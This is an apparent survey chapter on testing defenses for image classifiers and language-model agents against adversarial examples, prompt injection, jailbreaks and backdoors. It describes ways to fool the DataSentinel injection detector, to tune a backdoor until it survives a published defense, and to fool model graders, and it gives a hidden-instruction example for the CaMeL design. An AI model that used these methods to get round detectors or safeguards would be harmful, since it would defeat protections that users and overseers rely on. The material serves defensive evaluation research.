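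Liu and colleagues assumed that the attacker can rewrite the data at will and has white-box access to the application, the detector and the wording of its instruction. Only the key is secret. The detector raised almost no false alarms and missed at most 7% of the attacks made with nine existing methods. It also did well against three adaptive attacks, but the researchers report that it is less effective when the attacker wants a wrong answer to the user's own task, as when a spam message tries to pass a spam check.

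Nasr and colleagues avoided that exception by choosing two different tasks. The application was supposed to judge whether a text was positive or negative, and the attacker wanted it to identify spam instead. Their reinforcement-learning attacker earned a high score when the application switched tasks and the detector still repeated the key. The attacker learned to present the new task as a clarification of the old one. The application then did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defense, and the detector missed the attack every time.

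The key passes both of Carlini and colleagues' tests, but an attacker can get past DataSentinel without knowing it. The attacker only needs the detector to repeat the key, whatever it is, whereas reading an encrypted message requires having the key. *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* (2025) traces this weakness to known-answer detection in general and presents a handwritten attack that needs neither white-box access nor extra computation. Liu and colleagues had assumed a strong attacker, but their test attacks made too little use of what that attacker was allowed to do.

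### Compute and query budgets

Nasr and colleagues give the attacker plenty of computing power because they want to know whether a defense works, not how much computation it takes to break. A defense can legitimately rely on an attack needing more computation than anyone has. Trying every 128-bit key, for example, would take about 10^19 years at a trillion tries per second. But they don't accept this argument for a defense that a cluster of ordinary AI chips could break in a day.

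Queries are different because the defender can limit them. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's four-layer spam detection, in which the top layer looks for automated activity and so blocks attackers who send many test posts in a short time. Blocked attackers usually can't tell which layer caught them. It is reasonable to claim that a defense withstands up to 100 queries if the defender enforces that limit, including against people who open many accounts. Against MELON with Llama, though, successful searches typically needed only 13 queries.

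The number of queries is also a poor measure of effort. In a 2021 contest, participants had to get ten phishing pages past seven detectors, and four teams succeeded completely. The winners, a team of two, used only 320 queries but finished on the last of the contest's 42 days. A person working alone came third with 608 queries and finished on day 12. The fourth team used 9,982 queries, probably with an automated method that took little human work. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2024) add in *SoK* that researchers should count the computing time an attack uses on the attacker's own machine.

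### Do real attackers compute gradients?

Apruzzese and colleagues, several of whom work in industry, argue that research has drifted away from the attackers that companies face. They looked through about 4,600 of the 9,174 pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain in July 2022 before they had found 100 that might be deliberate attempts at evasion. The attackers had mostly used simple tricks, such as blurring or cropping a logo or changing the style of a company's name. Since defenses cost money, Apruzzese and colleagues want threat models to include the costs to both sides, so that companies can deal with likely attacks first.

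Others have made similar arguments. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that expensive defenses against gradient attacks are a poor investment for systems that watch network traffic for intruders, because outsiders can't see such a system's gradients and normally can't query it. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* reports that attacks on commercial image-recognition services are less effective than earlier research suggested.

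The evidence from phishing is suggestive but limited. In the slides for a 2023 talk, Apruzzese and colleagues wrote of the claim in their title, "We cannot prove it (yet)". Their sample contained only pages that the detector was unsure about, so it excluded any attack good enough to make the detector confidently wrong.

Attackers can adapt without gradients. Phishers blur logos because they expect detectors to read them, and the 2021 contestants saw only the detectors' scores. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) models an attacker who runs much the same search as a gradient attack but picks the changes to try at random. The search that defeated MELON didn't use gradients either.

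A reviewer of the paper by Apruzzese and colleagues thought it reasonable to claim that a defense is robust against attackers who can only send queries, but unreasonable to offer a defense that works only because attackers don't know what the defender is doing. Apruzzese and colleagues agreed but objected to rejecting papers merely because the attacker in them lacks perfect knowledge. On this view, a defense's inventor can assume the attacker has no access to gradients if real attackers have none, but should still test the defense against someone who has read the paper describing it. That seems right, because a company can keep its model's weights on its own servers but has much less control over who learns its methods.

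### Who moves first in a backdoor attack?

With adversarial examples and prompt injections, the attacker can design each input after the defense is in place. With a backdoor, the attacker often acts before the defender:

1. The attacker plants a backdoor in the training data or the model.
2. The defender trains or downloads the model, then checks or repairs it.
3. The attacker, or an unwitting user, supplies the trigger.

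If a defense is public, an attacker can adapt a backdoor to it before releasing the model, even though a backdoor in finished weights can't change in response to a later defense. The attacker can plant different backdoors in practice models, run the published defense on each one, and release the version whose backdoor survives. An adaptive test has to include this attacker, because backdoors that predate the defense are only a static attack set.

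Let D be the defender's published procedure, b the backdoor, B the set of backdoors that the threat model allows, and r the random numbers that the defender draws later. The defense has to keep this quantity low:

worst-case success = maximum over b in B of ( average over r of the attack's success after D(b, r) )

The attacker chooses the backdoor b knowing the defense D but not the defender's random choices r. A defender who picks test inputs at random after receiving the model therefore has a legitimate secret. The attacker can still test backdoors against many random draws and choose one that survives most of them.

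The defender's advantage is being able to act after the attacker. A backdoor from 2024 can't have been designed to evade a method invented in 2026. This advantage disappears for models released after the method becomes known.

The order of moves also depends on what the attacker controls.

| Attacker controls | When the attacker acts | What the attacker knows or must guess |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the training data | Before training | Must guess how training will turn out |
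| The finished weights | Before the defender receives the model | Knows the weights completely |
| The prompt | Each time the model runs | Can observe the defense and change the backdoor |

An attacker who supplies the weights has white-box access from the start, so keeping the weights private is no protection. An attacker who controls the prompt, as in prompt injection, can choose the attack after the defense is in place. Apruzzese and colleagues cite work by Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, who planted malicious behavior by changing a system's source code, not its training data. A defense that inspects only training data would miss that attack, so its threat model should explicitly exclude it.

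## What testing rules came out of these failures?

A precise threat model defines which attacks count against a defense, but a tester can still search for those attacks badly. Between 2018 and 2025, four groups of researchers, each including Nicholas Carlini, published advice on how to search well.

### From three rules to a checklist

Athalye and colleagues ended their 2018 study of nine image defenses with three rules: define a realistic threat model, make specific and testable claims, and test against adaptive attacks.

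Athalye and colleagues advise a defense's inventors to release their code and trained model so that others can test their claims. They also reject artificial limits on the attacker's computing time, as Nasr and colleagues later did.

Under the rule on adaptive attacks, an inventor who changes a defense after testing it must also attack the new version. Athalye and colleagues compare the last adaptive attack to the final test in ordinary machine learning, in which researchers measure a finished model on data they have held back.

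A year later, Carlini and colleagues expanded this advice into a checklist of 25 items. They included each item because they knew of several broken defenses whose flaws it would have exposed. Several items help a tester find out why an attack failed:

- If a defense makes random choices, fix them at one value and attack again. An attack that still fails is probably faulty.
- Remove the protective parts and attack what remains. If the model still looks robust, something else is blocking the attack.
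- Try a newly invented attack on a model that is known to be weak.
- Use attacks that work in different ways, including some that played no part in training. A defense that stops one attack will usually stop a near copy of it too.

The first item on the list is a warning not to follow it mindlessly, because a worthless defense could satisfy every item, and some of the strongest defenses, including the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, don't satisfy them all.

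### How to recognize a weak attack

An attack can fail because the defense works or because the attack is weak, and a tester can't distinguish the two from the success rate alone. Both guides therefore describe patterns that the results of any competent attack should follow.

A white-box attack should do at least as well as a black-box attack under the same limits. It can use every black-box method, so a worse result, as with thermometer encoding, means the tester has missed something, often a masked gradient. Averages can hide the problem, so Carlini and colleagues recommend comparing results picture by picture. Suppose a gradient attack succeeds on 60 of 100 pictures and a black-box attack on 40. The gradient attack has the higher total, but if 15 of the 40 are not among the 60, it missed 15 errors it should have found.

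The attack's success rate should also rise with the size of the permitted change, because a larger limit allows every change that a smaller one does. With no limit it should reach 100%, since the attacker can replace the picture of a cat with one of a truck. Accuracy should fall to chance even before that, once every pixel can move by half the brightness scale, because an attacker can then turn every picture the same flat gray.

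Tramèr and colleagues found that two of the thirteen defenses they studied had failed this check in the original tests. The first combines three networks with a detector. Its inventors' attacks left some handwritten digits correctly labelled even when each pixel could change by half its full range. The second protects speech recognition by transcribing the first part of a recording separately and checking that the result matches the full transcript. Its inventors' adaptive attack sometimes failed even with no limit on the change. Tramèr and colleagues wrote their own version, which always succeeded. It needed a median change of 46 on a scale of 65,536, compared with 41 without the defense.

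A gradient attack raises the loss step by step, and its success rate should level off once it can't raise the loss further. If doubling the number of steps still increases the success rate, the first run stopped too early. Carlini and colleagues write that white-box attacks on small color photographs usually level off within 100 or 1,000 steps, while black-box attacks can need more than 100,000 queries. Few realistic attackers could compute 100 steps but not 1,000, so a tester has little reason to stop early. However, a plateau shows only that more steps won't help that particular attack. The networks trained to disagree still lost accuracy to repeated and different attacks after extra steps had stopped helping.

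Random search should not find errors that a gradient attack misses. A picture has thousands of pixels and most random changes are harmless, so random search should be far less efficient than following a gradient. Athalye and colleagues suggest trying at least 100,000 random changes per picture. Against the defense with three networks, standard attacks did poorly, but a few thousand random attempts cut accuracy on handwritten digits to below 50%. This worked because the defense's own random sampling was so noisy that it mislabelled even unaltered digits 5% to 10% of the time. An attacker could therefore submit the same picture repeatedly until the defense made a mistake.

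These checks can miss a weak attack. *The Odds are Odd* tested its detector, which measures sensitivity to noise, with an attack aimed at the wrong goal. Tramèr and colleagues saw no clear warning signs in the paper, partly because it reported little beyond detection rates.

### When the attack pursues the wrong goal

Tramèr and colleagues concentrated on how to design an adaptive attack. Their general advice is to keep the attack simple, because it is easier to work out why a simple attack has failed. They add six themes:

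1. Attack the whole defense, or something close to it.
2. Find the parts that matter most and target them.
3. Choose the goal that makes the attack easiest, such as copying the scores of a normal picture.
4. Make sure that a higher value of the objective really means a stronger attack.
5. Try several search methods on the same objective.
6. Use a strong adaptive attack when combining a defense with adversarial training.

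The fourth theme concerns poorly chosen objectives, which extra computing power can't fix. An attack program searches for errors indirectly, by raising a number called the objective, which is supposed to be high when the attack succeeds. A tester can check an objective by imagining a perfect search that always finds the highest value the limits allow. If that search could still return a failed attack, the objective is not a faithful proxy for success.

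For example, suppose that three models vote on whether a picture shows a cat or a dog, and an attacker wants a cat labelled "dog". The attacker tries to maximize the average probability of "dog", and the permitted changes can produce either of these results:

| Altered picture | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.00 | 0.34 | Dog |
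| B | 0.49 | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.66 | Cat |

A perfect search returns picture B, which fails, although picture A would have succeeded. The median of the three probabilities is an objective that matches the attack's goal here, because it exceeds 0.5 exactly when at least two models classify the picture as "dog".

Tramèr and colleagues knowingly used the unfaithful average against EMPIR, a defense in which three networks of different numerical precision vote. Accuracy still fell to 1.5%. The inventors had reported 13.5%, even though they allowed changes about three times as large. A misclassified picture is an error however the attacker found it, so an unfaithful objective doesn't invalidate a successful attack. When an attack fails, though, the cause may be the unfaithful objective rather than the strength of the defense.

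### Planting errors for the attack to find

A more direct way to test an attack is to give it a model that is certain to contain errors. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, build such a model out of the defense itself:

1. They take a picture and make many randomly altered copies, some well inside the permitted limit and others exactly at its edge.
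2. They keep every layer of the defended network except the last, and train a new last layer to tell the two groups apart.
3. They check that the new layer makes no mistakes. Each copy at the edge now gets a different label from the original picture, so it is a known adversarial example.
4. They run the inventors' attack on the new classifier and record whether it finds any adversarial example.
5. They run a random search with about as many tries, to see how easy the task is.

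The test keeps the other layers because whatever obstructs the attack in the real defense probably obstructs it in the test too. An attack passes if it succeeds on at least 95% of pictures.

The original attacks on eleven of thirteen published defenses failed a test of whether they could find a planted error. Other researchers had already broken nine of those eleven defenses. The remaining two had no known break, so they were a chance to check whether failing the test predicts that a better attack will succeed. Zimmermann and colleagues broke both. The inventors' attack on the first defense found the planted error only 4% of the time, because a bug let part of the network keep changing during the attack. Fixing the bug and running 75 steps instead of 20 gave a perfect score on the test and reduced the defense's robust accuracy from 60.15% to at most 1%. The second defense was a detector that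 its inventors' attack had ignored. An attack that took the detector into account cut robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

Detectors need an extra test, because a detector may rarely flag anything on the artificial task, and an attack that ignores the detector could then pass by luck. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore also require the attack to pass a reversed version of the test, in which it has to find planted examples that the detector does flag.

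Two flawed attacks passed the test. The EMPIR inventors' attack pushed each picture away from the label the classifier had given it, not from the true label, so when the classifier was already wrong, the attack could correct it. This bug didn't show up in the test because the artificial classifier labels every original picture correctly. The other attack passed because the task was so easy that random search succeeded more than 75% of the time.

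Four of the stronger attacks that had broken defenses also failed the test. An attack that fails the test can therefore still find real errors, but a tester shouldn't treat it finding none as evidence of robustness. The test's difficulty is also adjustable. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest version and easing it until the attack passes, then checking that random search does much worse, though they leave the tester to decide how much worse is enough.

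### Six signs that an attack has gone wrong

*Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) presents six indicators for detecting faults in an attack while it runs, and a fix for each.

| Warning sign | Likely fault | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The gradient is zero or the program can't compute it | Part of the defense has no useful slope | Use a smooth substitute on the backward pass |
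| Tiny random changes move the loss by 10% or more | The gradient is too noisy to follow | Average over many random draws |
| The attack finds an error but returns another picture | Programming mistake | Keep the best picture found |
| The loss is still improving in the last ten steps | The attack stopped too early | Take more or larger steps |
| The attack fools a stand-in model but not the real defense | The attack ignores part of the defense | Include the whole defense in the objective |
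| The attack fails even with no limit on the change | The search is stuck | Change the objective |

Because of a programming mistake, many attacks return the last picture they try, even if an earlier one had already fooled the classifier. Pintor and colleagues found the mistake in the four most popular software libraries for such attacks. In their rerun of the k-Winners-Take-All test, it hid successful attacks on 23% of the pictures.

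They repeated the flawed tests of seven defenses, using 100 images for each, and at least one indicator raised an alarm every time. The original attacks had left robust accuracy between 32% and 95%, while the repaired attacks left at most 9%. The defense that kept 9% was k-Winners-Take-All. Two indicators were still correctly raising alarms for it after the repairs, since Tramèr and colleagues had already reduced its robust accuracy to less than 1%. No indicator raised an alarm for an adversarially trained model, which kept 48%.

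The study also shows why a standard set of attacks can't replace this work. AutoAttack is a widely used set of four attacks that need no manual tuning. According to Talluri, when its inventors ran it on more than 50 defended models in 2020, it lowered the measured accuracy of all but one, often by more than ten percentage points. Pintor and colleagues tried two of its attacks on their seven defenses. Against k-Winners-Take-All, the two attacks left accuracy at 35% and 28%. Against one detector, they left it at 3% and 68%, so a tester who ran only the second attack would have thought the detector fairly strong.

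When Pintor and colleagues applied the same two attacks to six more recent defenses, the attacks failed on some pictures even with no limit on how much the pictures could be changed. They call all six evaluations unreliable. That seems fair, but they checked only ten pictures per defense, and these failures don't show how far accuracy would fall under a better attack.

### Which rules carry over to text?

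Nasr and colleagues draw four lessons from breaking twelve defenses for language models. Small static tests are misleading, automated attacks can show that a defense is broken but not that it is sound, people still find attacks that programs miss, and models that grade the results are unreliable. The first two lessons were already familiar from work on image classifiers. The last two are mostly new, because programs were better than people at attacking image classifiers, and testers could see that a label was wrong without a grader.

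Nasr and colleagues advise people who design a defense to spend time attacking it by hand, since they often know best where it is weak, and to make it easy for others to attack it too. They want companies to tell human testers how the defense works. They also warn developers not to treat any particular automated attack as a target to beat, because it would then become another known attack that defenses are tuned to.

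The rules about the size of a change don't carry over well from images to text. Counting altered words is a poor measure because adding "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, while a complete rewrite can preserve it. In most prompt-injection tests, the attacker can write anything. An image attacker with no limit can always swap in a picture of a truck, but there may be no text that makes a well-designed agent email a stranger. A text attack that fails without a limit therefore isn't necessarily faulty.

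The number of tries is the nearest substitute. More tries can't reduce the number of targets reached, and testers should treat that total as the limit of what an attacker can do only once it levels off. For the attacking agents that Google DeepMind built in 2026, the total had not leveled off after 320 tries against Gemini 4 Argon, so a longer run would probably have found more failures.

Comparing white-box with black-box attacks is less informative for text. Gradient attacks on language models are unreliable, so a black-box search can easily outperform them even when the defense isn't masking gradients. Testers can still apply a broader version of the rule, that attacks designed for a defense should do at least as well as attacks borrowed from elsewhere. Some of Google's earlier adaptive attacks on Gemini failed this check.

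For jailbreaks, the counterpart of random search is repeating the plain request as many times as the attack is allowed to try. Plain requests often appear to succeed after enough tries, so a jailbreak has to beat their success rate.

The advice to attack the undefended model still applies unchanged. The search attack by Nasr and colleagues sometimes failed against GPT-5 Mini even without a defense, so when it fails against a defended GPT-5 Mini, the added defense may not be the reason. The search may be too weak, or the model's own training may have stopped it.

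### Graders that can be fooled

In jailbreak tests, researchers often use another language model to grade whether the tested model's answer is harmful. Nasr and colleagues point out that this grader is vulnerable to the same attacks as any other model.

Even a grader's ordinary errors add up over many tries. Suppose a grader wrongly marks 2% of harmless answers as harmful, and an attacker gets 100 tries at a model that never gives a harmful answer. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%, so the defense would look almost useless even though it never failed.

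The errors become more frequent when an attack program can see the grader's score, because the search then favors attacks that the grader scores too highly, as with the attacker that raised its score by repeating a phrase. The grader can also err in the other direction and make a defense look too good, for instance by missing a harmful answer in an unusual format.

Tests with agents often don't need a model grader, because ordinary code can check whether the agent did something like send a particular email. But in the competition that Nasr and colleagues ran, the automatic check misjudged some attempts, and human judges had to settle the appeals. For its automated attacks, the team read the successful ones by hand. This removes false successes but doesn't recover real ones that the grader missed, so a careful tester would also read a sample of the attacks marked as failures.

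### Do researchers follow the rules?

Researchers who propose defenses have been quickest to adopt the rules that readers can easily check. Four of the nine teams in the 2018 study had released complete code. All thirteen teams in the 2020 study by Tramèr and colleagues had released theirs or supplied it on request. Adaptive tests also became standard for image defenses between the two studies, but many were poorly designed.

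Pintor and colleagues wrote in 2021 that researchers had "mostly neglected" the guidelines because they are hard to apply. As evidence, they cited the same thirteen defenses, which they said came out after the checklist and still had flawed tests. At least one of the thirteen dates from 2018, before the checklist existed, so this slightly overstates the case.

More recent evidence is mixed. Nasr and colleagues and the studies of diffusion purification that Talluri describes found old mistakes in newer tests. But OpenAI and Google built powerful adaptive attackers to test their own models in 2026. These are individual cases, so they don't show how common good testing is.

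Software may make the rules easier to follow. Talluri's testing program, AUTO-ART, looks for masked gradients before it runs any attacks that need a lot of computation, and Talluri reports that 92% of its warnings were correct. That figure doesn't measure how many cases of masking the program misses.

Outside checks are still scarce because they take a lot of work. Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2019 that only one paper re-examined existing defenses for every ten that proposed one. They also report that in the 2018 study, Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long rebuilding the defenses as attacking them.

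## What evidence of robustness should convince a sceptic?

One successful attack within the threat model refutes a claim of robustness. A failed attack supports the claim only as far as that attack would probably have succeeded against a weak defense. Suppose a sceptic gives a new defense a 20% chance of being sound, and an attack breaks unsound defenses with probability s. If the attack fails, Bayes' rule gives:

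chance that the defense is sound = 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × (1 − s))

If a sceptic gives a defense a 20% chance of being robust, and it then survives an attack that breaks 10% of weak defenses, that estimate rises to 22%. It rises to 33% if the attack breaks 50% of weak defenses, and to 83% if the attack breaks 95%.

Nobody knows s, the probability that the attack would break a weak defense. Testers can estimate it from the attack's record against defenses known to be weak, or from whether it finds errors they have planted. A second failed attack adds little evidence of robustness if it fails for the same reason as the first, as happened with defensive distillation.

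### Zero successes in 300 trials

Suppose a tester draws 300 attacks at random from a fixed source and none of them succeeds. If each attack has a chance p of success, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^300, which drops to 5% when p is about 1%:

(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

If an attack fails in all of about 300 trials, the tester can put a 95% upper bound of about 1% on its success rate. By the rule of three, zero successes in n trials give an upper bound of about 3/n, so a bound of 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials.

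Even if new attacks come from the same source as the tested ones, a 1% upper bound on their success rate is not very reassuring. At a rate just under 1%, another 300 attacks have about a 95% chance of producing at least one success.

A bound on the success rate of one source of attacks does not limit the success rate of others. When weaker models ran Google DeepMind's agents for 150 tries, the agents had no success against Gemini 4 Argon in 100 scenarios, which puts that attacker's success rate below about 3% if the scenarios are typical. When Argon ran the agents, they succeeded in 13 scenarios.

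The trials also have to be independent. If a tester rewords one attack 300 times, all the versions may fail for the same reason and so provide little more evidence than one trial. A search that learns from its failures changes its attacks as it goes, so its tries aren't independent, but a tester can count each complete search as one trial. If a search makes 300 tries on each of ten targets and never succeeds, that is ten trials, and the upper bound on the success rate is 26%.

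A sceptic also needs to know which system was tested. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports a 0% attack success rate for Anthropic's Opus 5, but only with Auto Mode turned on, which scans incoming data for hidden instructions and blocks dangerous actions. Without it, the rate was 3.7%, worse than the 0.93% for another Anthropic model, Sonnet 5. People who use Opus 5 without these safeguards therefore can't rely on the 0% result.

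### Six kinds of evidence

The table ranks the main kinds of evidence, from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | What it establishes if no attack succeeds | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Static attack set | The defense stops those attacks | Every other attack |
| Existing attack programs, reused without changes | General methods fail at those settings | Attacks that take the defense into account |
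| The inventors' own adaptive attacks | The inventors found no way through | Faulty attacks and wrong goals |
| Standardized attacks | The defense resists a strong attack that its inventors did not design | Parts of the defense that the attack ignores |
| Independent attackers with the code and a reason to succeed | Skilled people tried and failed | Attacks they missed or could not afford |
| Proof | No attack within the stated limits can succeed | Attacks outside the limits, and false assumptions |

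The order of the two middle rows depends on the defense. For an ordinary image classifier, a good standardized attack is usually more informative than one devised by the defense's inventors. For a detector or an unusual design, a tailored attack is better evidence because the standardized one may not target the part that matters. A sceptic should ask for results from both kinds of attack.

A failed attack by independent researchers is better evidence of robustness than a failed attack by the defense's inventors, mainly because inventors' own tests have a poor record. Tramèr and colleagues weakened all thirteen of the defenses they chose, although nearly all had passed an adaptive test by their inventors. Incentives probably matter too. An inventor whose attack fails has a publishable result and little reason to keep trying, while an outsider gets a paper or a prize only if the attack succeeds.

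The lack of a published break is weak evidence of robustness unless someone capable is known to have tried to break the defense, and few people try. Even when inventors release their code, outsiders often can't use it. For *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) selected 211 papers on image defenses with public code, but managed to run the defenses from only 46. Most of the rest didn't work after a few hours of effort, usually because of outdated software or missing instructions. A sceptic can't count those defenses as having survived independent testing, though they aren't necessarily bad.

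### AutoAttack and RobustBench

The best-known standardized attack is AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (2020). It combines four attacks, and a picture counts as robust only if all four fail on it. Two follow the gradient in small steps, a third searches for the smallest change that alters the label, and the fourth tries random changes without using the gradient, with up to 5,000 queries per picture.

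The two step-by-step attacks in AutoAttack avoid common mistakes that testers make when setting up attacks by hand, such as choosing a bad step size. They start with steps twice as large as the total permitted change and check their progress at set intervals. If fewer than 75% of recent steps have raised the loss, they halve the step size and go back to the best picture so far.

Another common mistake is an objective that stops working when a classifier's scores are very large, as they were in defensive distillation. One of the two attacks therefore uses this objective:

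loss = −(score of the true label − best score of any other label) / (highest score − third-highest score)

If the scores are 5, 3 and 1 and the true label has the 5, the loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. Multiplying every score by 100 leaves the loss at −0.5, so a defense can't hide the gradient this way. Croce and Hein found that large scores still hid the gradient in newer work. In one published CIFAR-10 model, the gradient of the usual loss was zero for almost every pixel until they scaled the scores down.

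They recommend AutoAttack as a "minimal test" for new defenses and don't present it as the strongest possible attack.

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues) is a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack to compare defenses. It generally accepts only classifiers that have usable gradients, make no random choices and don't run a search while classifying. Defenses that break these rules often mask their gradients, so a fixed attack could overestimate their robustness. Excluding them makes the leaderboard's figures more reliable, but the figures don't cover those designs.

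The table shows the most robust model that RobustBench offers for download in each of three categories. CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 kinds of object. The last column, from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), gives the average loss of accuracy on unaltered pictures for robust models compared with undefended models of the same design.

| Pictures | Permitted change per pixel | Best robust accuracy | That model's accuracy on unaltered pictures | Average cost of robustness |
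|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8 levels | 73.71% | 93.68% | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 levels | 42.66% | 75.22% | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet | 4 levels | 59.68% | 78.62% | 8.5 points |

An ordinary CIFAR-10 or ImageNet classifier has a robust accuracy of 0% in the same tests. The best CIFAR-10 figure is about 28 points higher than the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues reported in 2017 against a weaker attack. This is real progress, but the best model still fails on a quarter of small photographs when an attacker makes barely visible changes to them.

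Bunzel argues that papers on robust models should always report how much ordinary accuracy was lost in making the model robust. If a paper reports only that a robust model is 84% accurate, readers can't tell whether the loss was two points or ten. Robust models are on average 12 points less accurate than the best undefended CIFAR-10 model of any design, but part of that gap comes from using older or smaller networks.

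A defense can also be tuned to AutoAttack, on purpose or by accident. Croce and colleagues therefore invite outsiders to submit adaptive attacks and aim to show the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found. One model, made by applying a method called MeanSparse to a trained network, has 75.28% robust accuracy under AutoAttack in Bunzel's data but 73.10% in RobustBench's table, probably because a stronger attack found more errors. The lower figure moves the model from first place to second.

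Language models have no test comparable to AutoAttack. Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) write in *Black-box, Adaptive, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful, Applicable... Attacks Are All You Need* that AutoAttack largely solved the problem of reliable comparison for image classifiers, but that a standard jailbreak attack is much harder to design. Two companies that report attack success rates for their models may therefore have tested them against attackers of very different strength.

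### Randomized smoothing

A proof of robustness covers every attack within its limits, including those nobody has invented yet. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proves such a guarantee for image classifiers of any design. The method adds random noise to many copies of a picture, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. The noise follows a bell curve, and σ is its typical size.

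The guarantee depends on how much the noisy copies of an altered picture overlap with those of the original. Suppose an attacker changes a picture by a total of d, measured on the scale that Carlini and Wagner used for defensive distillation. If d is small compared with σ, the two sets of copies have almost the same distribution. Any classifier, however erratic, must then give each label to a similar proportion of both sets.

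To make this exact, let p be the share of noisy copies of the original that get the most common label, and let Φ(t) be the probability that a standard bell-curve variable is below t. Cohen and colleagues show that after the attack this share is at least:

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ)

The label can't change while the share stays above one half, which is true for every d smaller than the certified radius:

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

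For example, if σ is 0.5 and 90% of the noisy copies get the label "cat", then Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and R is about 0.64. No change with a total size below 0.64 can change the smoothed classifier's label. If 99% of the copies get that label, R rises to 1.16.

The defender has to estimate p from a sample, using the same statistics as for failed attacks. If all of 100,000 noisy copies get the same label, p is at least 0.99993 with 99.9% confidence, and R is about 3.8σ. Random sampling is enough here because the defender chooses the noise and the attacker can change only the picture. The theorem converts an average over that noise into a limit on the worst case. A sample of attacks gives no such limit, because the real attacker can use different ones.

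The noise lowers accuracy because the classifier has to recognize pictures through it. The table shows Cohen and colleagues' results on ImageNet. "Certified" at a given radius means that the label is correct and the proof covers every change up to that radius.

| Noise σ | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Certified at radius 0.5 | Certified at radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 49% | 0% |
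| 0.50 | 57% | 46% | 37% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 38% | 33% |

An ordinary network of the same design is about 76% accurate. The zero in the first row comes from a limit of the method. With 100,000 samples per picture, the largest radius it can certify is 3.8 × 0.25 = 0.95, so no picture can reach 1.0. Running the network that many times also makes certification slow.

The certified changes are small. An ImageNet picture has about 150,000 color values, and a total change of 0.5 spread evenly over them moves each by a third of a brightness level. RobustBench's ImageNet test allows changes of up to 4 levels per pixel, and a certificate would need a radius of about 6 to cover them all. A small rotation can also exceed the radius, because it changes many pixels a lot. Adversarial training gives better measured results against larger changes, but nobody has proved that a stronger attack won't lower those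 results.

### Guarantees from the design of a system

Nobody has a useful equivalent of the certified radius for prompt injection, where an attacker may write almost anything. CaMeL, one of the defenses that Nasr and colleagues left out of their tests, instead limits what a successful injection can do. Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, describe a system that uses two language models and ordinary program code. Suppose a user asks an agent to send the project budget to the person named in the meeting notes:

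1. One model sees the user's request but none of the notes. It writes a short program that finds the notes, extracts the name and address, finds the budget and sends it.
2. A second model reads the notes and extracts the address. It can't use any tools.
3. A separate piece of software runs the program and keeps track of where each value came from and who is allowed to see it.
4. Before each action, this software checks the values against a set of security rules. A rule might allow the budget to go only to people who already have access to it, and otherwise require the user's approval.

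If the notes contain a hidden instruction to send out passwords as well, the second model may follow it, but it has no way to send anything. The program already exists and has no step for sending passwords. Planning first would not stop an attacker from writing a false address into the notes, so the system also has to track the source of each value and check it.

These protections don't depend on either model recognizing an attack, so a cleverly worded injection is no better than a clumsy one at adding a step. That independence is stronger evidence of robustness than a low attack success rate. On the AgentDojo benchmark, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its guarantees in place, compared with 84% for an undefended system.

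The guarantees have several gaps. An attacker can still corrupt text that the user reads, for example by making the second model summarize a bad review as a good one. The security rules may be too loose, and someone has to write them for each tool. If the system asks for approval too often, users may start to approve everything. Information can also leak indirectly. If a program loads a web page once for each unit of a secret number, the owner of the page can learn the number by counting the visits. Finally, the software that runs the program and checks the rules has to be free of relevant bugs.

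A sceptic should read the exact statement of a guarantee before its proof. MELON proves a bound, but its main assumption is about how an attack behaves, and an adaptive attacker could make that assumption false. CaMeL's central claim depends on fewer assumptions of this kind, although it covers only unauthorized actions and data flows.

### Can AI agents do the attacking?

Tramèr and colleagues wrote in 2020 that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. If that were true, every credible test would need many hours of an expert's time, and most defenses would never be credibly tested.

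A year later, Yao, Bielik and colleagues automated part of the work in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*. They noticed that experts mostly reuse the same parts, such as a known attack program, a new objective or a smooth substitute for a layer that blocks the gradient. Their tool first looks for layers it can replace or remove. It then tries many combinations of attack and objective on a few pictures, keeps the best quarter of the combinations, doubles the number of pictures and repeats. After choosing the best attack, it searches for another to use on the pictures that the first failed to fool.

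Yao and colleagues compared their automated attack tool with AutoAttack on 24 defended models. On ten of them, the tool found between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial examples. On the other 14, it was about as effective and usually twice as fast. But it could only combine parts that people had supplied, and the researchers thought that inventing new kinds of attack was out of reach for automation.

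AI agents can read a paper and write new code, so they aren't limited to a fixed list of parts. *AutoAdvExBench* measures how well an agent can write a program that produces adversarial examples, given a description of an image defense and its code. It includes 51 versions of real defenses from research code and 24 from a training course that rewrote published defenses to make them easy to analyze.

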